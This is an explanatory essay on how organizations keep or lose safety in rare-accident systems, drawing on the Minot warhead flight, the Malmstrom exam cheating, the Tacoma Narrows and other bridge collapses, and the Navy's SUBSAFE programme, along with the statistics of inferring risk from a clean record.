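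## Nuclear weapons: eight decades without an accidental detonation

Pandemics happen often enough to revive spending on preparedness, but there has been no accidental nuclear explosion in the 81 years since 1945. The people who guard nuclear weapons therefore have only lesser accidents to learn from. The Pentagon lists 32 involving American weapons between 1950 and 1980. In several of these, a bomb's conventional explosives detonated and scattered radioactive material.

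### Six warheads fly to Louisiana

In 2007 the US Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile and flying the missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Crews at Minot first had to replace the nuclear warheads with metal dummies. Six missiles hung from each rack, called a pylon, and a B-52 bomber carried one pylon under each wing.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. Minot's munitions staff replaced one of the two pylons due to fly on 30 August with one whose parts were closer to expiry. They updated the movement plan but not the documents crews used in their daily work. The crews therefore collected an unprepared pylon carrying six live warheads.

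The times below come from the Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight*. The details of the missed checks come from the Board and an official account by Baker (2007), *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*.

| Time | What happened | Missed check |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August, 9:12 a.m. | Crews enter Minot's storage area to collect two pylons | The crew opening the bunker should have checked every missile before any other work began |
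| Before the trailer leaves | The driver hooks up the trailer while the first crew is still checking | The driver should have inspected the missiles, and the control centre should have looked up the pylons in a database |
| By 5:12 p.m. | Crews finish loading the B-52 after eight hours, delayed by trouble with the pylon of dummies | The crew chief should have verified what the missiles contained before accepting them |
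| Overnight | The bomber stands on the tarmac for 15 hours without special guards | None, because everyone thought the missiles were unarmed |
| 30 August, morning | The B-52 takes off | The navigator should have checked all 12 missiles but looked only at the six dummies |
| 11:23 a.m. | The B-52 lands at Barksdale, and its crew goes to lunch | None |
| 8:45 p.m. | A transport crew arrives, and an airman notices something odd | None: this crew followed the procedure |
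| 10 p.m. | Barksdale has secured the warheads, more than 36 hours after they left the bunker | None |

Extra checks add little protection when they all fail for the same reason. If four crews each overlooked a live warhead once in 100 times, independently of the others, all four would miss it only once in 100 million, so the system was very safe on paper. But the crews at Minot all had the same reasons not to look. Their paperwork listed dummies, and they had already shipped more than 200 missiles.

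The procedures had also loosened over the years. Minot had once marked unarmed pylons with orange cones and placards on several sides, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force no longer required crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though it kept that rule for the warheads on land-based missiles. The first check in the bunker took about 45 minutes, so crews had begun hooking up the trailer before the check was finished. Some airmen told the Board that they did not think "verify" meant physically looking.

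The Air Force called the flight an isolated incident. Lewis (2007) objected in *An "Isolated Incident"* that such accidents may be very rare but are seldom isolated. Earlier inspections support him. According to the Sun Journal, Air Force units failed half of their nuclear safety inspections in 2003, including the one at Minot's bomb wing. Minot then received high marks in 2006, a year before the flight.

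### Less attention after the Cold War

The *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008), from a panel led by former defence secretary James Schlesinger, blamed the Air Force's declining commitment to its nuclear mission. In 1992 the Air Force had abolished Strategic Air Command, which ran its nuclear bombers and missiles. Bomber crews devoted ten of their 12 training missions to nuclear work that year, but by 2006 they commonly joined their units certified only for conventional weapons. Inspections had once been unannounced but now mostly took place on published dates, so units prepared hard for them and relaxed after passing.

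Funding for strategic forces fell by about 65% after inflation between 1990 and 2007. That figure alone doesn't show complacency, because the United States also cut its deployed strategic warheads by about 75%. But the task force argued that the work had not shrunk in proportion, since the Air Force still had to maintain 13 of its 20 weapon systems. The drop in rank of the officers responsible for nuclear forces is better evidence of complacency. In 1990 a four-star general ran a command devoted to nuclear forces. By 2007 no officer above the rank of colonel on the Air Force's headquarters staff worked mainly on nuclear weapons.

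Schlesinger's panel also wanted broader support for nuclear deterrence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticized the panel for moving from fixing problems to promoting the weapons. That criticism is fair for some of the panel's recommendations, but the missed checks were failures regardless of one's view of deterrence.

The Navy's nuclear mission suffered less after the Cold War than the Air Force's. Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) reports that Schlesinger's second review criticized inattention across the department but judged the Navy's stewardship credible. The Defense Science Board had noted that a rear admiral still ran a Navy organization dedicated to its strategic missiles. The Navy's task was also easier in one respect, because missile submarines had not come into routine use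 in conventional wars as B-52s had.

Advisory panels had warned about the decline since 1995. After Minot, three investigations produced 132 recommendations. Air Force generals told the Senate Armed Services Committee at its hearing *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) that they had completed nearly a quarter of the recommendations within six months.

### Cheating to score 100%

The Board's report after Minot described the land-based missile crews as tightly focused on their mission. In early 2014 the Air Force announced that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly exams or known about the cheating.

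Investigators found test answers on officers' phones while looking into illegal drugs. *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) says that four officers were at the centre of a ring that shared answers by text message, and that the cheating may have begun in November 2011. The investigation grew to include 100 officers, nine of whom were not found at fault. The base's commander resigned, and the Air Force removed nine other leaders.

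The pass mark on the Malmstrom tests was 90%, and the general in charge said none of the officers needed to cheat to reach it. They wanted 100% because commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions. Unlike at Minot, where nobody had looked closely enough, supervisors at Malmstrom checked the scores constantly. But they could not learn much from them, because a commander cannot tell who needs more training if everyone scores 100%.

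The response to Minot probably contributed to this. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) found that the Air Force had greatly increased inspections after 2007, and that passing them had replaced the mission they were meant to support. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that an earlier follow-up had already recommended fewer inspections. The 2014 reviewers credited the reforms with improving discipline, but said that attention had soon waned. Crews described harsh reactions to bad publicity, followed within months by business as usual.

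It is hard to tell whether the next round of reforms lasted. In November 2014 the defence secretary ordered corrective action across the nuclear forces. In 2017 GAO found that the Pentagon was tracking the recommendations, but GAO wanted it to document the risks better. A year earlier, investigators had uncovered LSD use among airmen who guarded missiles in Wyoming, and the Air Force disciplined 14 people. Since 2017 the Pentagon has withheld even the pass or fail grades of nuclear inspections, to avoid revealing weaknesses to adversaries. Outsiders therefore lost one of the few measures that had shown trouble at Minot in 2003.

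### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that, even with better management, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each device adds complexity and may encourage people to take more risks.

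Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley had been studying organizations that seemed to contradict this, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. These organizations had backups for people and equipment, trained constantly, let junior staff make urgent decisions, and had leaders who put safety first. The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked on the same question, stressed a shared culture that lets people act on their own but in compatible ways.

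Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces had never caused an accidental detonation or war, which seemed to favour high reliability theory. But Sagan found many near misses in the archives, including some that safety measures had helped to cause.

In the 1960s, the Air Force kept a B-52 circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base, commanders could have lost the radar and the plane at once, as they would in a real attack. Sagan also found a false alarm from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A test tape was running at a radar station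 when a satellite came over the horizon, and operators reported a missile heading for Florida.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this history better. He added that organizations often fail to learn from near misses, because the people who report on them want to avoid blame.

La Porte replied in 1994 with the article *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He said his group had described how a few organizations achieved unusually good records and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. The conditions they had found were demanding and might not be sufficient. He regarded the two approaches as complementary, since one is about why complex systems fail and the other is about how some organizations keep failures rare.

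Much of the dispute is about how to interpret a near miss. For Sagan, the false alarm of 1962 shows that the system produced dangers its designers had not imagined. A high reliability theorist can answer that people caught the error in time. Both theories are hard to refute, because Perrow's followers can say after a long safe period that the accident is still coming, and high reliability theorists can say after an accident that the organization was not highly reliable.

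Thule fits Perrow's theory well, because more careful crews would not have removed a danger that the safety plan created. Minot fits it badly, because the failures were simple and any of the crews had hours to look through a small window in each missile and see a live warhead. Minot supports La Porte's more modest claim that reliability takes constant work and declines when the work stops.

### What 81 clean years can prove

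The absence of a detonation limits how high the risk can plausibly have been. If detonations arrive independently at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this chance to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 81 years,

3 / 81 ≈ 0.037, or 3.7% a year.

If the chance of an accidental detonation were above 3.7% a year, eight decades without one would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. A rate of 3.7% would still make a detonation more likely than not within 19 years. But that figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, and much lower rates fit the record better. The updating formula used for floods, starting from 2% a year, would give about 0.8%.

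The real rate has surely changed, because American bombers flew on constant alert with live bombs until 1968 and engineers later fitted weapons with better safety devices. The 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list are therefore useful evidence, since a detonation might have happened in each. If we treat them as 32 equal trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 9% on the chance of detonation per accident. This figure is crude because some of the bombs had no nuclear core installed.

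Even a very low rate would not prove that the custodians had stayed vigilant. Air Force officials said that safety devices would have prevented a nuclear explosion if the Minot bomber had crashed, although a crash could have scattered plutonium. Those devices worked whether or not anyone had checked the missiles, so the absence of accidental detonations may be due more to warhead design than to the custodians' vigilance.

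### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that some clean records are also misleading because people can only look back on a history that left someone alive to do so, an effect they called the anthropic shadow. If a type of catastrophe usually kills everyone, survivors will find few or no examples of it in their past, however common it is.

Let P be the chance that the catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that it then kills everyone. Among histories that still contain observers, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

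P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

Suppose P is 10%. If the catastrophe never causes extinction, Q is 0 and the share is also 10%, so survivors' records are accurate on average. The share falls to about 5.3% if Q is 50%, and to about 0.1% if Q is 99%.

One accidental detonation could destroy a city, but billions of people would survive to record it. The chance that it would cause human extinction is practically zero, so the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because people can only observe histories they survived, explains almost none of the absence of accidental detonations since 1945. This bias matters more for an accident that starts a nuclear war, to the extent that such a war could kill everyone, and most for a catastrophe that would leave no survivors.

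Critics object that long survival is evidence of low risk, because it is more likely if the risk is low. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe the opposite result, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either zero or 1%, and both seem equally likely at the start. At 1%, the chance of surviving 81 years is 0.99^81, or about 44%. Someone who counts survival as evidence lowers the probability of the 1% risk from 50% to 0.44/1.44, or about 31%. Someone who ignores survival, because no observer could have seen anything else, leaves it at 50%. Christopher King argued in 2023 that the second approach is inconsistent, because a person choosing in advance how to bet after the 81 years would choose the odds that count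 survival as evidence.

Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. But even someone who doesn't count survival as evidence ends up no more worried than before. The anthropic shadow can remove the reassurance of a clean record, but it is not evidence that the danger is high. Survivors need other evidence for that, such as the number of false alarms, though they cannot learn from their own history how often a false alarm would end in extinction.

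## Bridges: repeated success and ever larger designs

A nuclear warhead changes little from one year to the next, so its past safety is some guide to its future safety. Bridge engineers can seldom rely on past safety in this way, because when a type of bridge works, they make each new one a little different, with a longer span and less steel.

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. *The 30 year failure cycle* (Brady, 2013) describes the pattern they found in a few famous bridge failures. Engineers applied a method that had worked to larger and leaner designs, until an effect that had hardly mattered in the early bridges became large enough to destroy one. The designers had provided all the strength required by accepted practice, which ignored that effect. In Sibly and Walker's account a designer, "perhaps a little complacent, simply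 extended the design method once too often".

### From the Dee to the box girders

Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering and history at Duke University, developed the idea in a series of essays. His 2004 essay in American Scientist goes through the failures in order.

The Dee Bridge, a railway bridge of cast-iron beams braced with wrought iron, collapsed in 1847. At nearly 100 feet it was the longest of its type, and the government inspector more or less admitted approving it because so many similar bridges were standing. The Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm in December 1879 with a train and 75 passengers on it. Its engineer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force it may have met. The Quebec Bridge was to have the longest cantilever span in the world, but parts of it buckled during construction in 1907, and 75 of the 86 workers on it died.

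In 1970 two steel box-girder bridges, whose decks rest on hollow steel beams, buckled during construction. Four people died at Milford Haven in Wales and 35 at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, according to Firth's *Learning from history*.

The Tay Bridge fits the pattern least well. It was the longest bridge in the world, but none of its spans was longer than those engineers had built before, and the court of inquiry also found bad construction and maintenance.

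### Tacoma Narrows: a longer span with less steel

The fourth failure in the sequence, in Washington State in 1940, is the best documented. The roadway of a suspension bridge hangs from cables and would sag under every passing truck if it were flexible, so builders stiffen it, traditionally with a deep steel framework called a truss. American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down* gives the old rule of thumb that the main span should be at most 150 times the depth of the stiffening.

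A newer method, deflection theory, seemed to make much of this steel unnecessary. A heavy deck pulls the cables tight, and tight cables are hard to push out of shape, so they do part of the truss's work. For a cable with span L and sag f that carries a weight w per foot, the horizontal tension is approximately

H = wL² / (8f).

Leon Moisseiff introduced the theory to American suspension bridges with the Manhattan Bridge in 1909 and then advised on several of the largest ones. At Tacoma, the state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had designed an $11 million bridge with a truss 25 feet deep. Moisseiff offered to build one for about $7 million, with solid steel girders only 8 feet deep. The federal agency paying for much of the bridge preferred the cheaper design.

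Most of the dimensions below come from WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, by the state's transportation department.

| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Depth of stiffening (feet) | Span ÷ depth | Width (feet) | Span ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington (1931) | 3,500 | None when it opened | – | 106 | 33 |
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 | 25 | 168 | 90 | 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 | 11 | 209 | 74 | 31 |
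| Eldridge's Tacoma design (not built) | 2,600 | 25 | 104 | 39 | 67 |
| Tacoma Narrows (1940) | 2,800 | 8 | 350 | 39 | 72 |

Eldridge's bridge would have been almost as narrow for its length as Moisseiff's, because traffic forecasts justified only two lanes. The two designs differed mainly in depth. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's design believe it would have survived the wind that destroyed Moisseiff's bridge.

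Moisseiff also made the cables flatter, with a sag of 232 feet instead of 260. By the formula, his cables would have been about 30% tighter than those in the other design for the same weight per foot. According to *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022), three engineers who reviewed the plans in 1938 relied on this argument. They said they had not had time to check the stresses but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff", and they thought the span could safely be even longer. They cited the George Washington Bridge as proof that a bridge could do without a truss. But the theory relied on weight, and that bridge's deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, more than five times as much as Tacoma's.

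Some people did object. T. L. Condron, another reviewer, recommended widening the bridge, though he deferred to Moisseiff on the rest. Eldridge thought the state was spending too little to get a good bridge. A federal field engineer refused to approve the finished structure, but his superiors overruled him.

### Motion that seemed harmless

The deck moved noticeably in the wind while workers were still laying it. Moisseiff assured them that this was not a problem. When the state's toll bridge authority asked him about it, he said that two of his recent bridges, the Bronx-Whitestone and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine, moved similarly but less. Sibly and Walker also cited earlier signs, from small undulations on the Golden Gate to potentially destructive ones on the Thousand Islands Bridge. Because all these bridges were still standing, engineers considered the motion a nuisance, much as NASA's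 managers came to treat eroded seals as acceptable.

Tacoma Narrows opened on 1 July 1940, and drivers came to enjoy the bouncing. Eldridge told a newspaper that it was not dangerous, but the authority still tried to stop it. Shock absorbers at the towers made no noticeable difference, and cables tying down the side spans snapped in the first windstorm. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor, tested a 54-foot model in a wind tunnel and recommended adding curved plates to the girders so that the wind would not hit a flat surface. The authority had just ordered the steel when the bridge fell.

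On the morning of 7 November the wind rose from 38 to 42 miles per hour. The deck had been moving up and down in waves, 38 times a minute, but it suddenly began to twist instead, 12 times a minute. The roadway tilted as much as 45 degrees each way, and about an hour after the twisting began, most of the main span dropped into the water. Griggs (2022) reprints the conclusions of the federal board of inquiry, which thought that a clamp on the north cable had slipped and probably started the twisting.

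The usual explanation for the collapse is now torsional flutter. As the deck twists, it changes the flow of air around it, and the altered flow pushes the deck further in the direction it is already turning. This can happen in a steady wind, because the deck's own movement sets the rhythm. School physics courses often attribute the collapse to resonance, in which regular gusts push a structure at its natural rhythm, but the American Physical Society calls that explanation incorrect.

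Let g be the fraction by which the wind enlarges the twist in each cycle, and d the fraction that friction in the structure takes away. After n cycles a twist that began at size A₀ has the size

A₀ × (1 + g − d)ⁿ.

If friction outweighs the wind's push and the twist shrinks by 2% per cycle, it halves in about 34 cycles, but if the wind's push is greater and the twist grows by 2% per cycle, it doubles in 35, which would take three minutes at Tacoma's 12 cycles a minute. (The 2% is invented, and in reality the growth eventually slows.) A slightly stronger wind or a slipped clamp can be enough to turn shrinkage into growth, so months of safe bouncing were poor evidence about the twisting. The board found no sign that the vertical waves had done structural damage, so the people who called those waves harmless were nearly right.

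Specialists still disagree about details. Arioli and Gazzola (2015) note in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* that the reason for the sudden switch to twisting remains unclear.

### An old danger that engineers had forgotten

Wind destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, most of them much smaller than Tacoma Narrows. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied such failures and added deep trusses and diagonal stays to his own bridges. These worked so well that later engineers stopped thinking about the problem. They then left out the stays and made the trusses thinner to save money and make bridges more elegant. A few months after the Tacoma Narrows collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, wrote that the bridge's motions were not new and "had simply been forgotten".

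This complicates Sibly and Walker's pattern, because the effect had not been negligible in small bridges. It had wrecked several, and engineers had controlled it with precautions whose purpose their successors forgot. The Tacoma bridge was far more flexible than any other long suspension bridge, but engineers had assumed that its size alone would protect it. The federal board found that nobody had expected wind to endanger a bridge that large.

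### Does a bridge type fail every thirty years?

The failures came in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970, 28 to 33 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested there might be a communication gap between one generation of engineers and the next. The engineers who develop a method know which assumptions worried them, but their successors learn the formulas and a list of bridges that stood. Petroski similarly thought that major failures happen about once in a professional generation.

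The regularity looks striking. If the first and last dates are fixed and the three between them fall at random over the 123 years, the chance that every gap is at least 28 years is

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ ≈ 0.0007,

or about 1 in 1,400. But that calculation is fair only if someone chose the failures without regard to their dates. Sibly and Walker selected theirs afterwards from a much longer list, and other choices would spoil the rhythm. Wind destroyed the Wheeling suspension bridge in 1854 and the Niagara-Clifton in 1889, for example. They were cautious about the interval themselves, and offered it as "a point for discussion" more than a serious finding.

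The generational explanation also fits some of the cases badly. Moisseiff himself had brought deflection theory into American practice three decades earlier, rather than inheriting it from a more cautious founder. He had inherited a neglect of wind, but the last of the ten wind failures was 51 years before Tacoma. Box girders were relatively new and had spread quickly in the 1960s, so a generation had hardly had time to forget their limits. And new engineers join the profession every year, so it isn't obvious why forgetting about cantilevers, suspension bridges and box girders should follow the same schedule.

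In 1993 Petroski tested the pattern by forecasting that cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables attached directly to towers, would be the type most likely to suffer a major failure around 2000. Their designers had intended them for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s some were approaching 3,000. Their cables also shook unexpectedly in wind and rain, much as suspension bridges had bounced in the 1930s. Engineers fitted dampers, which absorb motion, and no large modern cable-stayed bridge collapsed in the way he had feared.

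Two footbridges ran into trouble at about the expected time. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and designers had ignored this because it had never mattered. The frequency of these pushes was close to the natural frequency of both bridges. When the deck began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more.

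That illustrates the mechanism very well but only weakly supports the forecast, because Petroski had predicted the failure of a different type of bridge and neither footbridge collapsed. He acknowledged some of this in an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), where he wrote only that the Millennium Bridge's closure "could be interpreted as a major bridge failure" and that the failure he had predicted might be late.

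A highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in August 2007. When Discover asked Petroski whether this was the predicted disaster, for *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, he said that 2007 "might still be in the range". He later decided that it did not fit, because the cause was undersized connecting plates and not a new kind of behaviour. If a collapse can be seven years early or late and still count as on time, the window covers 15 of every 30 years, and a random failure has an even chance of falling within it.

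Later collapses have not supported Petroski's forecast either. A footbridge at Florida International University fell in 2018, killing six people, and *Learning from failure*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, links the collapse to calculation errors, inadequate checks and indifference to warning signs. The Morandi Bridge in Genoa, an unusual cable-stayed bridge from the 1960s, fell the same year and killed 43, but court-appointed experts blamed corrosion. Petroski's forecast puts the next failure at about 2030. The test would be fairer if someone specified now which type of bridge, which years and how much damage would count.

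### Counting successes or measuring the next step

The thirty-year interval is probably a coincidence, but the danger of extrapolating from smaller designs does not depend on it. Some effects grow with size through geometry alone. If every dimension of a beam is made k times larger, its weight grows by a factor of k³ but its cross-sectional area by only k², so the stress from its own weight grows by a factor of k. A beam that needs 5% of its strength to hold itself up would need all of it at 20 times the size. Galileo's 1638 book begins with stories of large ships and obelisks that broke although their builders had carefully copied the proportions of smaller ones.

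A rough model shows how this can mislead someone who relies on the record. Suppose there is an unknown limit to slenderness, measured by span ÷ depth, and that every bridge below it stands and every bridge above it falls. Then only the most slender bridge still standing is informative, and a hundred sturdier ones add nothing. Suppose also that doubling the ratio always has an even chance of crossing the limit. One simple formula with that property gives the chance that the next bridge falls as

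1 − s/t,

where s is the highest ratio known to be safe and t is the ratio of the next bridge. The step from the Golden Gate to the Bronx-Whitestone has a risk of 1 − 168/209, or about 20%. The step from there to Tacoma Narrows has a risk of 1 − 209/350, or about 40%.

An engineer who judged the risk only by counting successes would have grown more confident with each bridge, even though the steps up in size, and the true hazard, were getting larger. By Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that the next bridge fails is 1/12, or about 8%, after ten bridges without a failure, and 1/22, or about 5%, after twenty.

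Real bridges have no single limit of this kind. The George Washington Bridge stood without a truss because it was so heavy. Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn’t Collapse* credits the survival of the Deer Isle Bridge, a close relative of Tacoma Narrows, partly to its smaller size and partly to changes by its engineer, David Steinman. The percentages are therefore only illustrations, but each additional difference between a new design and the old ones makes a simple count of successes less useful.

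The count may also be incomplete. Eldridge said that New Yorkers had done everything they could to keep the Bronx-Whitestone's bouncing secret. Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* reports that a box-girder bridge fell in East Germany in 1973, killing four people, and that the authorities kept the collapse secret until after the Berlin Wall came down.

Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge and sat on the federal board, defended taking such steps. He wrote that neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide when a structure is much larger than its predecessors, and that engineers must accept some failures in order to make progress. If no bridge ever failed, engineers would probably be using far more steel than they needed. Ammann's position is reasonable when a bridge can fall without killing anyone, as Tacoma Narrows did, and engineers can study the wreckage.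 It is much less reasonable when the first failure could be a catastrophe, as some people fear with increasingly capable AI.

Engineers can learn about some dangers without waiting for a collapse. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, an advisory board studied wind on suspension bridges from 1942 to 1954, and wind-tunnel tests guided the design of the replacement bridge at Tacoma, which opened in 1950 with trusses 33 feet deep. The federal government now requires wind-tunnel tests for the bridges it helps to pay for, so this precaution no longer depends on designers remembering the 1940 collapse. But a test covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Before the Passerelle Solferino opened, its engineers had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to reveal unwanted vibrations, but it still swayed when the public walked across.

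## The US Navy's submarine safety programme since 1963

The US Navy's worst submarine disaster occurred on 10 April 1963, when the nuclear submarine USS Thresher, the first of her class, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians aboard died. Less than two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a submarine safety programme, and has never lost a submarine certified under it. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, calls the programme "a shining example".

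### What sank Thresher

Nobody knows exactly why the USS Thresher sank, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. At least one pipe joint probably failed, and seawater flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the flooding. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. As a last resort, the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes froze and blocked them.

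The shipyard had already found signs of trouble with the joints. Thresher had about 3,000 that were sealed with a silver alloy and exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During her last stay in the yard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Of those, 14% fell below standard. If the untested joints were no better, more than 400 were defective. Suppose each of 400 bad joints had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a deep dive. The chance that at least one would fail is

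1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%.

The Navy's court of inquiry made 19 recommendations. According to Sullivan, the investigations found fault with the specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures.

### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE has only two aims: to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in anyway. Engineers identify every structure and system that matters for either aim, and the programme's rules apply only to those. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The narrow scope keeps staff focused on the two aims. A programme responsible for every hazard has to rank them, and in years without accidents, the hazards that have never caused trouble get the lowest priority.

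Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies nothing without what it calls objective quality evidence, however good the work was. NASA (2002), a study of what the space agency could learn from the programme, defines this as a statement of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Workers sign for what they did, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine.

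This rule counters the normalization of deviance because a run of safe dives does not count as evidence of safety. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to sail, whereas NASA's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Experience could not replace the records, because no navy dives often enough to confirm by counting failures that the joints are reliable enough. To keep the chance of any failure among 3,000 joints below 1% per dive, each joint must fail less than about once in 300,000 dives.

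Certification can also lapse. When workers open up anything inside the boundary, that part stays uncertified until they have signed for the repair and its tests and an independent reviewer has checked the paperwork. Critical equipment needs fresh inspections at set intervals, and if the crew or the shipyard misses one, the Navy can forbid the submarine to submerge. This counters the slow erosion of routine checks because a missed check can have consequences before an accident happens, whereas homeowners who let their flood insurance lapse may not notice until a flood.

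Auditors come from outside the project and work for the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which oversees the design, construction and maintenance of the Navy's ships. After construction and after each major overhaul, they examine a submarine's records and a sample of its equipment. They also visit shipyards, contractors, the fleet and NAVSEA's own headquarters to see whether people are following the procedures. Outsiders are more likely to notice a shortcut that has become local custom, such as the single sheet of paper that marked unarmed missiles at Minot.

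The Navy divides authority over each submarine among three offices to counter pressure from budgets and deadlines. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a separate group of engineers controls the technical standards, and the safety office checks compliance. Any of the three can halt certification, and the programme manager cannot relax a standard without the approval of the other two. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held up this separation as a model for NASA. It thought SUBSAFE was "relatively immune to budget pressures", which NASA's study attributed to the principle of "no certification, no submarine".

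Every year NAVSEA's submarine staff also attend training about Thresher. They watch a video about its loss and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. The training helps prevent the loss from being forgotten as one generation of staff replaces another. Someone who joined the Navy at 20 in 1963 was 60 when Sullivan testified, so most of the people certifying submarines by then had to learn about Thresher second-hand.

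The Navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, is separate from SUBSAFE but shares some of its practices. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to see the results of any neglect. It also records the reason for every technical requirement, so that later engineers do not forget a precaution's purpose and drop it, as bridge designers dropped Roebling's stays. By 2003 the Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident, which puts the accident rate below about 0.05% per reactor-year by the rule of three.

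### Exemptions and complacency

The Navy made a serious exception to its new rules within four years. USS Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Navy wanted submarines back at sea sooner to meet its Cold War commitments. SUBSAFE had added to the delays because its higher standards made parts such as seawater piping scarce. According to Leveson, the Chief of Naval Operations approved a shorter overhaul and postponed the required SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion also did not get the improved emergency systems that the Navy had decided on after Thresher sank.

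USS Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Leveson thinks the most likely cause was one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploding in the torpedo room, though some people have blamed a Soviet attack. A full overhaul would probably not have saved her, since SUBSAFE does not cover weapons. But the claim that the Navy has never lost a certified submarine excludes Scorpion only because the Navy had let her skip certification.

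A wider decline followed in the 1980s. In 1984, 21 years after Thresher sank, NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and the next year it set up an independent office to strengthen compliance. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed or caused incidents. A group of senior experts reviewed the programme from 1986 to 1988, and the loss of Challenger made the review more urgent. Sullivan summarized their findings as "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements.

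So the training, records and audits of the first two decades had not prevented complacency. They may have slowed it, but there is no similar navy without SUBSAFE to compare. Unlike NASA with the shuttle, the Navy looked for the problem and corrected it before another submarine sank. NAVSEA reports that Sullivan later lectured on a cycle in which complacency leads to the next tragedy. The Navy seems to have interrupted that cycle in the 1980s, partly because of the Challenger disaster.

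### The falsified steel tests

The longest known failure began at about the time of that review and continued for three decades. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made steel castings for submarine hulls. The Navy required strength and toughness tests on each batch so that the steel would not fail in events such as a collision. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, changed failing results to passing ones for more than 240 batches over 32 years. These batches made up about half of the castings the foundry produced for the Navy, and the steel went into 30 submarines.

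In May 2017 an employee in the foundry's laboratory noticed that someone had altered the test cards. Court filings don't indicate that managers knew before then. The foundry had changed owners twice, in 2007 and 2008, and neither new owner found the fraud. The second, Bradken, was the Navy's leading supplier of such castings and paid $10.9 million to settle the government's claims. Thomas pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months in prison. The judge called the fraud "a crime of pride and ego" and said Thomas thought she knew better than those who set the standards.

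The Navy then spent nearly $14 million, including the cost of 50,000 hours of engineering work, assessing the parts and the risk to the submarines. It decided to monitor some of the substandard castings in service. Prosecutors said the fraud had put sailors at greater risk in collisions and other impacts (Johnson, 2020).

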